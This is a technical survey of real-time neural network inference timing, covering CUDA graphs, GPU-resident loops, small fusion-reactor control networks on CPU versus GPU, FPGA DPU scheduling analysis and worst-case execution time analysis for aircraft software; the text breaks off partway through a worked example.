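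CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. A CUDA graph records a network's whole series of kernels once, and the CPU can then start the series with a single command instead of launching each kernel separately. In NVIDIA's *Getting Started with CUDA Graphs*, a kernel that computes for 2.9 microseconds takes 9.6 microseconds if the CPU waits for it to finish before launching the next. It takes 3.8 microseconds if the CPU launches 20 in a row without waiting, and 3.4 in a graph.

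A CUDA graph helps more when a network has more kernels. The CPU needs about 2.5 microseconds to relaunch a graph on newer GPUs, almost regardless of the graph's length, according to NVIDIA's *Constant Time Launch for Straight-Line CUDA Graphs and Other Performance Enhancements*. *Towards Efficient Edge AI for Power Flow in Renewable-Rich Grids* (2026) uses a graph on an Orin Nano for a network with about 200 small kernels per step. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* reports roughly 20 to 100 microseconds per launch on Jetson boards, so 200 separate launches could take 4 to 20 ms if none of them overlapped with computation.

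Large networks lose time this way too. In *FlashRT*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed the original version of a robot control model on a Jetson AGX Thor, a newer board. They estimate that no kernel was running for 50 of the 223 ms each decision took.

### Keeping the loop on the GPU

All of these measures leave the CPU in every cycle. Sinha and colleagues instead put the whole loop into one CUDA graph. The CPU sets up the camera and display, reserves memory on the GPU, records the graph and launches it once. The GPU then repeats these steps:

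1. The network card writes each frame straight into the GPU's memory.
2. A small kernel checks whether a new frame has arrived.
3. If there is none, the loop sleeps for a set time and checks again.
4. If there is one, a control kernel starts the processing steps, which run one after another in a fixed order. A neural network can be one of them.
5. The last step writes the result to a place where the output device can read it, such as the display's image buffer. The loop then goes back to checking for frames.

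The CPU only supervises. To stop the loop, it sets a flag that the control kernel reads once per iteration.

This design also adds delays. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the control kernel and the transitions between steps took at most about 13 microseconds per iteration. The loop also sleeps between checks, so a frame that arrives just after one check has to wait for the next check. The default sleep in NVIDIA's user guide is 500 microseconds. A shorter sleep makes the loop respond sooner but uses more power.

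### From camera to display

Sinha and colleagues tested the design with a camera running at 1080p and 60 Hz, connected to an IGX Orin, an industrial relative of the Jetson boards, with a separate RTX 6000 Ada GPU. A circuit lit an LED in front of the camera at the start of a frame, and a light sensor on the monitor detected when the LED appeared on screen. The same clock timed both events. Jitter here means the longest time minus the shortest.

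| Pipeline | Average (ms) | Longest (ms) | Jitter (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU-driven, frames go through CPU memory | 24 | 35 | 22 |
| CPU-driven, frames go straight to GPU memory | 16.2 | 18.83 | 4.83 |
| GPU-resident | 12.81 | 13.35 | 0.66 |

Sending frames straight to the GPU's memory removed most of the jitter, and taking the CPU out of the loop removed most of what remained. Even with direct transfer, the fastest CPU-driven frame took 14.0 ms, longer than the slowest GPU-resident one.

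The researchers also timed the software processing separately, and its jitter fell from 1.70 to 0.01 ms and its longest time from 2.60 to 0.31 ms. A 0.5 ms sleep between checks would by itself cause up to 0.5 ms of variation, so either the sleep was much shorter in this test or the 0.01 ms excludes the wait for the next check. The second explanation seems more likely, because the GPU part alone took 0.302 to 0.307 ms in a sample run on the page for NVIDIA's *IMX274 GPU-Resident Application*, an earlier version of the same program.

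Software processing became 0.66 ms faster on average, which is only a small part of the 3.4 ms gain from camera to display. The rest must come from receiving frames and handing them to the display. Jitter from camera to display fell by 4.17 ms, which is one refresh interval of the 240 Hz monitor. The CPU-driven version may sometimes have just missed a refresh and had to wait for the next one. If so, the gain would be different with another monitor, or with a motor that accepts commands at any time.

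Sinha and colleagues all work for NVIDIA, and they compared the company's new software with its older software on its own hardware. The camera pipeline has no neural network. It only reconstructs the colours of each frame, corrects them and displays the result.

### Smaller gains for inference alone

Sinha and colleagues separately tested five image-classification networks on a workstation with the RTX A6000, running each 50,000 times. The CPU-driven version was already well optimised, with a CUDA graph and an isolated core. On an otherwise quiet machine, GPU-resident execution reduced jitter and standard deviation by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 for three of the networks and made little difference for the other two.

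The gap widened when other programs used the disk and memory heavily. For four of the networks, the CPU-driven version's jitter rose to between 1.05 and 2.15 ms. The fifth, EfficientNet-B0, had a median of 0.83 ms but a jitter of 98 ms, because at least one run stalled. At 60 frames a second, a stall that long lasts almost six frames. The GPU-resident version's jitter stayed between 0.009 and 0.086 ms for all five networks.

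Isolating the control program's core did not fully protect it from busy programs on other cores. Sinha and colleagues attribute the stalls to parts of the system that all cores share, such as drivers and memory. Busy-waiting brought the CPU-driven version of a small matrix calculation on an IGX Thor close to the GPU-resident version, but it did not remove the long delays for the image classifiers.

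GPU-resident execution does not reduce interference inside the GPU. The longest latencies rose when five GPU-resident loops ran instead of one, even though each loop had its own share of the GPU's cores. The loops still share a cache and memory, much like the workloads on the Jetson boards. The engineer also has to lock the GPU's clock speed and fix its memory layout in advance.

This design simplifies worst-case analysis for a hard deadline, because the analysis no longer has to cover Linux and the driver in each cycle. It still needs a bound on the execution time of every GPU kernel, and 0.31 ms is only the longest time observed. The output device also has to accept results directly from the GPU. The display does, but Sinha and colleagues list direct control of motors as future work.

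### Small networks at a fusion reactor

DIII-D is a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma. Plasma is a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Some instabilities in the plasma grow within milliseconds, and the controller has to counter them with magnets, heating beams and gas valves. Neural networks estimate quantities such as the plasma's temperature and density, or predict instabilities.

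These networks are tiny, and the framework in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) runs them on CPUs in cycles of roughly 5 to 50 ms. It usually uses Keras2c, which turns a network into plain C code and can handle only about 3 megabytes per network.

In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the facility should move such networks to GPUs. They ran eleven networks with 3,000 to 8 million parameters on a DIII-D server with a 16-core processor and an A100, a data-centre GPU. Seven ran 1,000 times a second, and the rest ran less often. A network missed its deadline if it had not finished when its next run was due. The inputs were random numbers, so the tests measured timing, not control of a plasma.

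### Four busy programs on one core

One of the networks, RTCAKENN, reconstructs the plasma profile in about 0.3 ms on a CPU core with Keras2c. Chen and colleagues ran it 1,000 times a second for 20 seconds while four other programs kept the same core busy. With ordinary scheduling, it missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines.

Linux's fair sharing explains almost all of this. Five programs shared the core, so the network got about 0.2 ms of every millisecond but needed 0.3, and it fell further behind each cycle. The 20,000 runs need about 6 seconds of processor time, which takes 30 seconds at a fifth of a core. They were scheduled over 20 seconds, so the last output should come about 10 seconds late. The longest delay in the test was 10.7 seconds. With only one other busy program, the network got 0.5 ms of every millisecond and missed no deadlines.

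Running the network on the A100 barely helped, and it still missed 18,937 deadlines. A program on the CPU spent about 0.2 ms per cycle busy-waiting for the GPU, which used up its entire share of the core. The program fell behind only slowly, and its outputs were at most 0.2 seconds late, but nearly all of them missed the 1 ms deadline.

Real-time priority removed all the misses in both versions. With four busy programs running, the longest response took 0.34 ms on the core and 0.26 ms with the A100.

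Chen and colleagues also removed the settings one at a time on an idle core, with the network on the A100. Without real-time priority, the cycle typically started 27 microseconds late instead of 2. The longest response rose from 250 microseconds to 601 without a CUDA graph, and to 512 when Linux could move the program between cores. None of these runs missed a 1 ms deadline, so the settings matter mostly for networks with much tighter deadlines or much more competition for the core.

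### Why a CPU core can beat an A100

Two of the eleven networks had no CPU version. One CPU core was faster than the A100 for seven of the other nine when each network ran alone. The table gives p99 response times in microseconds. The second CPU column shows times with the fastest of three newer tools, usually XLA, a compiler that optimises the whole network at once.

| Network | Parameters | CPU core, Keras2c | CPU core, fastest newer tool | A100 |
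|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM predictor | 3,000 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 28 |
| TM predictor | 12,000 | 32 | 16 | 97 |
| TORBEAM-NN mini | 32,000 | 32 | 3.9 | 37 |
| Diag2Diag | 123,000 | 147 | 21 | 36 |
| ELM embedding | 143,000 | 127 | 12 | 38 |
| RTCAKENN | 160,000 | 306 | 102 | 216 |
| ECHO | 185,000 | 280 | 13 | 67 |
| TORBEAM-NN | 745,000 | 1,234 | 96 | 90 |
| INPA CNN | 1.4 million | 1,857 | 203 | 82 |

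A GPU has thousands of cores, but a small network with a single input can't keep them busy. Most of its time goes into copying the input, launching the kernels and collecting the result. This cost is nearly the same for a network of 3,000 parameters as for one of 100,000. A CPU core has almost no such cost, but it does the arithmetic mostly in sequence, so its time grows with the size of the network. The two are equally fast at about

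n = F / c

parameters, where F is the fixed cost on the GPU and c is the CPU time per parameter. Keras2c needs 1 to 2 nanoseconds per parameter. With c = 1 nanosecond and F = 35 microseconds, the GPU is faster above 35,000 parameters. XLA often needs only about 0.1 nanoseconds, which moves the limit to 350,000.

The choice of software therefore matters as much as the choice of processor. With Keras2c, DIII-D's usual tool, the CPU core would have beaten the A100 for only three of the nine networks.

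F also depends on the network's structure. RTCAKENN runs about a hundred small kernels almost one after another, so it takes 216 microseconds on the A100, while the larger INPA CNN takes 82.

The INPA CNN runs faster on the A100, but whether a larger network needs the A100 depends on how much time its task allows. The ELM predictor is part of a group of networks that forecast edge-localised modes, which are bursts of energy at the edge of the plasma. The controller allows 200 microseconds for the forecast. The whole group takes 22 microseconds on a CPU core and 122 on the A100, so either would meet the deadline if nothing else were running.

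A processor core can also be slower when it has less to do. With one of the newer tools, TORBEAM-NN took 89 microseconds when it ran 1,000 times a second but 228 microseconds at its actual rate of 400 times a second. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect on the GPU, whose clock drops when it is often idle. A network should therefore run at its real rate during profiling, since running it more often can make it look faster than it will be in use.

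### Fourteen networks on one GPU

An experiment at DIII-D needs several networks at once. Chen and colleagues assembled a set of 14, with more than one network for two of the tasks. Twelve of them ran together on the A100 without missing a deadline. The other two are much larger and take 2.0 and 2.7 ms per run. When they added these, the small networks began to miss their 1 ms deadlines.

The researchers gave the more frequent networks priority on the GPU, but the networks still missed 39,321 of 621,000 deadlines in three 20-second runs. Priority only decides which waiting kernel starts next, so a small network can still have to wait for a large network's kernel to finish. If the small network has many kernels, this can possibly happen several times in one inference. Diag2Diag had a p99 of 36 microseconds alone and 2,121 microseconds in this test.

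The researchers merged all networks that ran at the same rate into one engine, a program that runs them as if they were a single large network. After the merge, none of the 14 networks missed a deadline in 60 seconds of testing.

However, a merged engine delivers all its results together, so the fastest network has to wait for the slowest. The p99 of every network that ran 1,000 times a second became 823 microseconds. The ELM predictor's p99 was 61 microseconds when it shared the GPU using priorities, 28 when it had the GPU to itself and 3.6 on a CPU core. The merged engine met the test's 1 ms deadline, so its miss rate alone would make it look acceptable, but 823 microseconds is four times what the controller allows for predicting edge-localised modes.

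A single CPU core handled sharing better, running the nine most frequent networks with no missed deadlines and every p99 at or below 176 microseconds. The core runs the networks one after another, so Chen and colleagues could predict a network's response time by adding up the times of the networks ahead of it. For the typical network, the prediction was accurate to within 5%. Scheduling analysis for FPGA accelerators starts from the same kind of sum.

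With the small networks on the core and the large ones on the A100, the ELM predictor again had a p99 of 3.6 microseconds, but one of the large networks missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines. It had missed none when everything ran on the GPU. Without the small networks, the GPU was sometimes idle long enough for its clock to drop from 1,410 to 765 MHz, and 104 of the misses happened at the lower speed. Locking the clock, as GPU-resident execution requires, might prevent most of these misses.

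### Choosing a processor for a small network

For a small network that handles one input at a time, an engineer should first try one CPU core, with real-time priority and an optimising compiler. The network can stay there if it runs faster than on the GPU and finishes well before its deadline. Otherwise it should run on the GPU. In either case, the final test has to run all the networks together at their real rates.

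The 350,000-parameter limit applies to one server and to dense networks, which use each parameter once per input. A convolution uses each parameter at many positions in an image, so it needs far more arithmetic for the same number of parameters. Most camera networks are therefore better suited to a GPU, even if they have few parameters.

Embedded boards have slower CPU cores than servers, but launching work on their GPUs also takes longer. *GR2PO* (2026) timed networks that control simulated walking robots on a Jetson TX2, an older board. A network with 127,000 parameters took 0.73 ms on the CPU and 1.36 ms on the GPU. One with 608,000 parameters took 2.65 ms on the CPU and 1.52 ms on the GPU. Linear interpolation puts the limit above which the GPU is faster near 300,000 parameters. This is close to the server's limit only because the board's CPU and GPU are both many times slower than the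 server's.

The TX2 timings are for single networks running alone. On a board whose CPU and GPU share memory, a large network on the GPU can still slow down a small one that has been moved to the CPU, as the language model did to the robot tasks in Zhang and Ma's tests. Real-time priority can't prevent this, because the small network is waiting for memory, not for the processor.

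## FPGA accelerators: meeting deadlines when several networks share the chip

A network that is too large for a CPU core can run on a GPU or on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture by loading a new design. Many embedded chips combine an FPGA with ordinary processor cores, and the two share one main memory.

Designing a separate circuit for every network is slow and error-prone. AMD, which makes many of these chips, offers a general processor design for convolutional networks, called the deep-learning processing unit (DPU). AMD's software rounds a network's weights to 8-bit numbers and compiles the network into DPU instructions.

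A single DPU takes almost exactly the same time for every image, but when a chip has several DPU cores, networks have to queue and the cores compete for memory. One research group therefore checks before deployment that every network will meet its deadline. Another uses the FPGA as a backup for a GPU, switching to it when a run is about to be late.

### Why a single DPU is so regular

*Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoC Platforms* (Restuccia and Biondi, 2021) reports running times for six driving networks on a ZCU102, an AMD development board. Restuccia and Biondi added their own measuring circuit to the FPGA, in parallel with the DPU's connections so that it would not disturb them. A lane-detection network took between 7.09 and 7.12 ms over 1,000 runs on randomly chosen street images. None of the six networks' running times varied by more than 0.03 ms.

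The CPU loads the instructions and weights into memory and starts the DPU, which then runs on its own until it signals that it has finished, so no operating system or driver can delay it partway through. The DPU follows the same instructions for every image, and the amount of data it moves changed by less than 0.1% between runs. Most of the remaining variation in running time comes from delays in the external memory. Post-processing still runs on the CPU, and its running time can vary as much as before.

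*Deadline-Guarded Edge Inference with FPGA Preemption*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested DIII-D's networks), compares an FPGA directly with a GPU. Over 10,000 images, an 8-bit ResNet-50 averaged 10.36 ms on a DPU, and the slowest run took only 0.42 ms longer than the fastest. On a Jetson AGX Orin, it averaged 5.14 ms, but the gap between the slowest and fastest runs was 12 ms.

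GPU latency does not always vary this much. In a later test in the same paper, a ResNet-50 running alone on the same type of board took 13.4 ms on average and 13.5 ms at the 99.9th percentile. The paper does not explain the difference, which may come from software or clock settings.

### Three problems with several cores

The ZCU102 has room for three small DPU cores, which can run three networks at once. In *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*, Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement with AMD's standard software and found three obstacles to predictable timing.

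The software assigns networks to cores in rotation, in the order they start. With six networks, each core gets two, even if two of the six need most of the computing time. When separate programs load the networks, the starting order can change from one startup to the next, and the assignment changes with it.

Each core handles requests first come, first served, and cannot interrupt a network once it has started. An urgent network may have to wait for all the others on its core. If each of them has at most one request in the queue, the longest response time is

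R = ΣC_h

where C_h is the worst-case execution time (WCET) of network h and the sum covers every network on the core. R is the same for all of them, however different their deadlines are.

The cores also share one memory controller, so a network's execution time, which is steady on a single DPU, varies with what the other cores are reading and writing.

### Budgets, chunks and priorities

Aromolo and colleagues deal with memory first, because the later steps need a dependable execution time for each network. They place a circuit between the cores and the memory controller that gives each core a budget of memory traffic per period. A core that uses up its budget waits for the next period. Each of the three cores gets a third of the bandwidth, which limits how much any one core can slow the others.

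They then cut each network between layers into two, three or four chunks and compile every chunk as a separate network. The output of one chunk becomes the input of the next. A core still cannot interrupt a chunk, but it can run another network between two chunks.

The estimated worst-case execution time (WCET) of a chunk is the longest of 10,000 runs on one core, with the other two cores replaced by circuits that request memory continuously.

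Next, they assign the networks to cores, starting with the network that needs the largest share of a core's time and putting each on the core with the most time left. If this assignment fails the timing analysis, they try two other packing rules. AMD's software assigns cores in rotation and doesn't let them choose one, so they load tiny dummy networks until the core they want is next.

Finally, they bypass AMD's queue by sending each core only one chunk at a time and keeping the other requests in a queue of their own. When a core finishes a chunk, the waiting chunk with the highest priority runs next. Networks with shorter deadlines have higher priority.

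### The response-time analysis

The analysis examines each core separately. Aromolo and colleagues take it from Buttazzo, Bertogna and Yao (2013), in *Limited Preemptive Scheduling for Real-Time Systems. A Survey*, which covers schedulers that restrict when one task may interrupt another. The networks on a core have numbers in order of priority, and network 1 is the most urgent. For network i:

- C_i is its WCET, the sum of the WCETs of its chunks.
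- L_i is the WCET of its last chunk.
- T_i is the shortest time between two of its requests.
- D_i is its deadline, which is no longer than T_i.
- B_i is the blocking time, the longest chunk of any less urgent network on the core. The exact value is one clock tick less, because that chunk must start before the request arrives. If there is no less urgent network, B_i is zero.

In the worst case, network i and all the more urgent networks send requests at the same moment, just after the longest less urgent chunk has started. They then send further requests as often as they are allowed to. Counting from that moment, the last chunk of network i's k-th request starts at the smallest positive time s for which

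s = B_i + k·C_i − L_i + Σ (⌊s/T_h⌋ + 1)·C_h

The term k·C_i − L_i is the time for network i's earlier requests and for every chunk of the current request except the last. The sum covers the more urgent networks, h = 1 to i − 1, and adds C_h for each of their requests that has arrived by time s. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

Since s appears on both sides, the engineer starts with a low estimate, puts it into the right-hand side and repeats this with each result until it stops changing. Nothing can interrupt the last chunk, so the response time is

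R = s + L_i − (k − 1)·T_i

A later request can be slower than the first, because more urgent requests that arrive during the first request's last chunk have to wait and may then delay network i's second request. The analysis therefore covers every request in the longest stretch during which the core is continuously busy with networks 1 to i and any initial blocking. Network i meets its deadline if the largest R among these requests is no more than D_i.

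The same method works for other resources that cannot be interrupted. *Parametric Schedulability Analysis of Fixed Priority Real-Time Distributed Systems* (Sun, Soulat and colleagues, 2013) applies it to messages on a CAN bus, which connects the controllers in a car, and treats each message as a single chunk.

### A worked example

Suppose an urgent network takes 5 ms to run, receives an image every 12 ms and must finish each image before the next arrives. It shares a core with a slow network that takes 20 ms and runs every 100 ms. The example ignores overheads and the clock tick in B.

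If the slow network runs in one piece and has just started, the urgent one waits 20 ms and finishes after 25 ms. The next image for the urgent network arrives at 12 ms, but its result is not ready until 30 ms, 18 ms later. One run of the slow network therefore causes two missed deadlines in a row.

Now the engineer cuts the slow network into four chunks of 5 ms. The urgent network has B = 5, C = 5 and L = 5, and no other network has higher priority. For its first request,

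s = 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 ms, and R = 5 + 5 = 10 ms.

It now meets its deadline with 2 ms of slack. The slow network has B = 0, C = 20 and L = 5, and the formula becomes

s = 15 + (⌊s/12⌋ + 1)·5.

Starting from s = 0, the right-hand side gives 20 ms. A second urgent request arrives before 20 ms, which raises s to 25 ms, and a third raises it to 30 ms. The fourth arrives at 36 ms, so s stays at 30 ms and the slow network finishes after 35 ms. It would have needed at most 25 ms if it had run in one piece, but the extra 10 ms is acceptable because there are 100 ms between runs.

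The urgent network can wait up to 12 − 5 = 7 ms, so three longer chunks of 6.7 ms each would also be short enough.

### What splitting costs

Real networks seldom divide so evenly. Aromolo and colleagues measured these times for six networks, in ms:

| Network | Longest run, unsplit | Longest run, four chunks | Sum of the four chunks' longest times | Longest chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 286 | 297 | 306 | 211 |
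| ResNet-18 | 127 | 131 | 149 | 54 |
| GoogLeNet | 180 | 191 | 223 | 115 |
| MobileNetV3 | 77 | 83 | 111 | 37 |
| SqueezeNet | 52 | 60 | 101 | 35 |
| EfficientNet-Lite | 67 | 74 | 108 | 40 |

Even when ResNet-50 is cut into four chunks, an urgent network may have to wait 211 ms for it. With only two chunks, the longest takes 222 ms, so the two extra cuts shorten the longest wait by only 11 ms. More evenly placed cuts might help, but a cut is possible only where no connection skips past it.

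The analysis has to add up the chunks' longest times, because they might all occur in the same run. For SqueezeNet this sum is almost twice the unsplit time, although the longest complete run took only 60 ms. Most of the apparent overhead of splitting SqueezeNet therefore comes from this worst-case assumption.

To test whether shorter waits make up for this overhead, Aromolo and colleagues generated 500 random sets of 4 to 12 tasks for each setting and counted those in which the analysis found that every task would meet its deadline. When they could choose between two, three and four chunks for each set, their framework did better than the standard software in every setting. With only four tasks, the standard software sometimes did better than the versions with three or four chunks, but with six or more tasks it did worse than every split version. Two chunks usually worked best.

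Each version cut all the networks into the same number of chunks. Cutting the most urgent network on a core doesn't help, because no other network may go ahead of it. Cutting only the long, less urgent networks would probably let more sets pass.

### What the guarantee depends on

AMD does not publish the DPU's internal design or provide a tool for analysing its worst-case timing. The execution times in the analysis therefore come from measurement, and the guarantee depends on their accuracy. In the worked example, the urgent network still meets its deadline if a 5 ms chunk takes up to 7 ms. If a chunk takes longer than that, the urgent network can miss its deadline despite the guarantee.

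EfficientNet-Lite's longest run took 67.1 ms unsplit and 64.2 ms when split into three chunks. Splitting adds work, so the most likely explanation for the shorter time is that the longest of 10,000 runs varies by a few milliseconds between tests.

The load circuits make the test harsher than normal use, but they imitate only traffic from the FPGA. Programs on the CPU use the same memory, but the budgets do not limit them. Aromolo and colleagues isolated their control software from other processes during the tests. A program that writes to memory as heavily as Kang's did on the Jetson boards could raise execution times above the measured maximum.

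Restuccia and Biondi had earlier tried to calculate an upper limit on a single DPU's running time instead of relying on its longest measured run. They multiplied the number of memory accesses by the longest delay per access and allowed for work that the DPU does in parallel. For a YOLOv3 object detector, their formula and published counts give about 18 ms, compared with a longest measured time of 8.02 ms. The limit is so high because they assumed that every access takes the longest delay and that the memory handles one access at a time.

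They lowered this limit by about a quarter by moving the DPU's instructions to a separate memory on the chip. However, the delay per access was still measured, so the result falls short of the proven bounds engineers seek for aircraft software.

### Rescuing a run that is about to be late

Chen and colleagues accept that a GPU will sometimes be late and keep a smaller network ready on an FPGA. Their system, built from a Jetson AGX Orin and a ZCU102, handles each image as follows:

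1. The CPU sends the image to both the GPU and the FPGA. The GPU starts its network, and the FPGA only stores the image.
2. When the GPU reaches a chosen point in the network, the CPU notes the elapsed time and, for some predictors, the state of the hardware.
3. A predictor on the CPU estimates when the GPU will finish.
4. If the estimate is within the deadline, the GPU continues and the FPGA discards the image. Otherwise, the CPU stops the GPU's run and the FPGA processes the image with the smaller network.

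The researchers trained four types of predictor on runs in which a second network loaded the GPU to varying degrees. The simplest fits a straight line relating finishing time to elapsed time. The other three, a linear regression, a decision tree and a random forest, also use readings such as processor load and temperature. Each runs in less than a millisecond.

The smaller network starts from the original image, because sending the GPU's partial results to the FPGA could take longer than running a small network from the beginning. How accurate the smaller network can be depends on when the system makes the prediction. In an example with a 16 ms deadline, ResNet-50 classifies 76.2% of images correctly on the GPU.

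| Average time of the check (ms) | Backup network | Time on the FPGA (ms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | ResNet-50, 8-bit | 11.7 | 75.6% |
| 6.6 | MobileNetV2 | 4.5 | 71.9% |
| 11.6 | MobileNetV1 | 2.6 | 67.8% |
| 13.8 | MobileNetV1, compressed further | 0.7 | 51.9% |

An early check leaves time for an accurate backup but makes the rest of the GPU's run harder to predict. When ResNet-50 ran alone, Chen and colleagues got the best results by checking at 11.6 ms and using the simplest predictor.

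The backup has less time to spare than the table shows, because a slow run tends to reach the check later than average and the signal to the FPGA takes another 0.6 ms. With the check at 3.3 ms, the backup would finish at 15.6 ms on average, so a delay of 0.4 ms would make it late too. With the check at 11.6 ms, the margin is 1.2 ms.

### Accuracy and remaining misses

Chen and colleagues measure "effective accuracy", in which a late answer counts as zero. They set the deadlines so that 10 to 20% of unprotected runs would be late. The table below shows effective accuracy relative to the accuracy of the GPU's network without a deadline.

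| Network on the GPU | Deadline (ms) | Misses without and with backup | Effective accuracy without and with backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (classifies images) | 16 | 10% → 0.5% | 0.90 → 0.98 |
| Faster R-CNN (detects objects) | 111 | 15% → 1.7% | 0.85 → 0.97 |
| PointPillars (detects objects in 3D) | 180 | 20% → 1.0% | 0.80 → 0.96 |

They compared the system with two alternatives for ResNet-50, using deadlines from 15 to 18 ms. One always ran the smaller ResNet-18 on the GPU. It never missed a deadline, but its accuracy was about 70%, compared with an effective accuracy of 74 to 75.6% for the system with a backup.

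The other alternative was an early-exit network, which has extra output layers partway through and stops at the first one whose confidence is high enough. Its effective accuracy was only about 60%. Training the extra outputs made the final one less accurate, and the network stops based on confidence, regardless of the time left. A difficult image can therefore take as long as the full network and miss the deadline.

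For this task, a third alternative looks better: running the 8-bit ResNet-50 on the FPGA every time. It takes 11.7 ms and is 75.6% accurate, so it would meet all four deadlines and at least match the combined system. Chen and colleagues reject an FPGA-only system because 8-bit networks lose accuracy and an FPGA has room for few large networks. That argument is stronger for the other two tasks, where the best FPGA networks reach only 90% and 87% of the GPU's accuracy. Running the most accurate FPGA network for all three tasks would also take 153% of the DPU's time.

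When all three tasks share one FPGA as a backup, they again have to compete for a processor that cannot be interrupted. A request fails if the FPGA is busy. The most accurate backup for Faster R-CNN takes 68 ms, long enough for four ResNet-50 deadlines to pass. Chen and colleagues simulated these conflicts to choose the checks for each task. With these checks, 14% of ResNet-50's requests for a backup failed. These failures account for nearly all of its 1.4% miss rate.

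The plan chosen by simulation had the highest average effective accuracy, 0.963, with miss rates of 1.4 to 1.7%. Using the latest possible check for every task lowered the miss rates to between 0.4 and 1.0%, but also lowered effective accuracy to 0.958. Effective accuracy counts a late answer as no worse than a wrong one, so the latest checks are the better choice when a late answer does more harm, as with a hard deadline.

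### A guarantee before deployment or a rescue during a run

The response-time analysis covers every pattern of requests that its assumptions allow, including patterns that never occurred in testing. But it reserves time for worst cases that may never happen. It also applies only to the networks it includes, so adding another requires repeating the analysis.

A rescue lets the engineer use a larger network that is usually fast enough and give up accuracy only on slow runs. But some runs are still late, because the predictor misses them or the backup is busy. At 60 images a second, a 0.5% miss rate produces more than 1,000 late answers an hour, which may be acceptable for a firm deadline but not for a hard one.

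The two methods could work together if the FPGA ran a backup for every image and the system used the backup's answer only when the GPU was late. This would need no predictor. ResNet-50's 2.6 ms backup would occupy the FPGA for about 16% of the time and use some extra energy. Designers could then use the response-time analysis to check that the backups for all tasks are always ready in time.

The PointPillars backup takes 34 ms, but ResNet-50's backup must start within about 11 ms of its image reaching the FPGA, so an engineer would have to split the PointPillars backup or give it a separate core. Neither group tested such a system, and it would guarantee only the timing. When the GPU was late, the answer would come from a network that misclassifies about a third of images.

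## Aircraft software: proving an upper bound on inference time

The guarantees for FPGA accelerators rest on measured execution times, but for software that an aircraft depends on, engineers want a proven bound on the worst-case execution time (WCET). Researchers in Toulouse can compute such bounds for small and medium-sized neural networks by running them as plain C code on ordinary processor cores, which makes inference much slower.

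### What certification asks about timing

The maker of an aircraft system has to convince an authority that the system complies with the regulations. *CertifAI chair* (Pagetti, 2023) describes certification as the evaluation of the maker's argument for compliance. The accepted way to make this argument is to follow mature standards.

The standard for aircraft software is DO-178C. *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues, 2023) takes two requirements from it for neural networks. The code must be traceable, meaning that it computes the same function as the trained network and engineers can follow it back to a formal description of that network. Engineers must also be able to compute a tight bound on the code's worst-case execution time (WCET), which restricts the software and hardware they can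 use. The deadline comes from the system that the software controls.

Guidance specific to machine learning is still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a concept paper in 2024, and European and American standards bodies are drafting a joint standard, ED 324 / ARP 6983. Pagetti's group contributes to its section on implementation. According to *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026), the draft was still unpublished in March 2026. Meanwhile, engineers can work to the DO-178C requirement for timing.

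### Why tests cannot prove a worst case

A common way to estimate the worst-case execution time (WCET) is to run the program on representative inputs, take the longest time and add a margin of, say, 20%. TUHH's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* calls this highly unsafe, because the tests may not have included the input that takes longest.

If a layer has 128 neurons and each takes slightly longer when its result is negative, the layer is slowest when all 128 results are negative. If each result is negative half the time, independently of the others, this happens for only one input in 2¹²⁸, so testing is extremely unlikely to include such an input.

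The time also depends on what the processor did before. The same instruction can take far longer when its data is not in the cache, the small fast memory close to the core. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) explains that starting every test with an empty cache is not a safe way to allow for this on many powerful processors.

Wilhelm and colleagues use the term "timing anomalies" for effects such as a cache miss that shortens a program's total running time. Their example is the Motorola ColdFire 5307, which predicts the outcome of a branch and fetches instructions in advance. A wrong prediction loads useless instructions into the cache. If the processor first has to wait for a cache miss, it may never make that prediction, and the program then finishes sooner.

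### From a program to a bound

Static analysis doesn't run the program at all. It usually works on the compiled machine code, because the compiler may have changed the structure of the source code:

1. The tool recovers the control-flow graph. Its nodes are blocks of instructions that always run from start to end, and its edges are the possible jumps between them.
2. It finds the largest number of times each loop can repeat, by working out which values the loop counters can take. The engineer supplies any limits that the tool can't find.
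3. It models the cache and the pipeline, in which the processor works on several instructions at once. At each point in the program, it determines which data must be in the cache, whichever path led there. The other accesses may be slow.
4. It finds the costliest path through the graph by integer programming, which chooses whole numbers to maximise a sum under a set of constraints.

For the last step, let tᵢ be the longest time that block i can take and xᵢ the number of times it runs. The tool maximises

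Σ xᵢ · tᵢ

on condition that the program enters each block as often as it leaves it and that no loop exceeds its limit. This avoids listing every path separately. Integer programs can take very long to solve, but a quick approximate answer won't do. A path that is only nearly the costliest would give a limit that is too low.

The bound is usually higher than the true WCET because the tool has to assume the worst case wherever it can't rule it out. Suppose a loop runs 100 times, and its body takes the full time once and half that time in the other 99 passes. Counting the full time for every pass almost doubles the result. Tools reduce this error by analysing different situations separately, such as the first pass through a loop and the later ones.

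### A dense layer with three neurons

Here is the calculation for a layer with four inputs and three neurons, using invented cycle costs. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its four weights, adds up the products and its bias, and replaces a negative sum with zero. The processor has no timing anomalies. Everything except the weights is already in fast memory, and the cache fetches four weights at a time, which is one neuron's worth.

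| Part of the program | Cycles each time | Most times it can run | Cycles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the layer | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Start a neuron | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Multiply and add | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Wait for four weights | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Check the sign and store | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Replace a negative sum with zero | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The constraints behind the third column are

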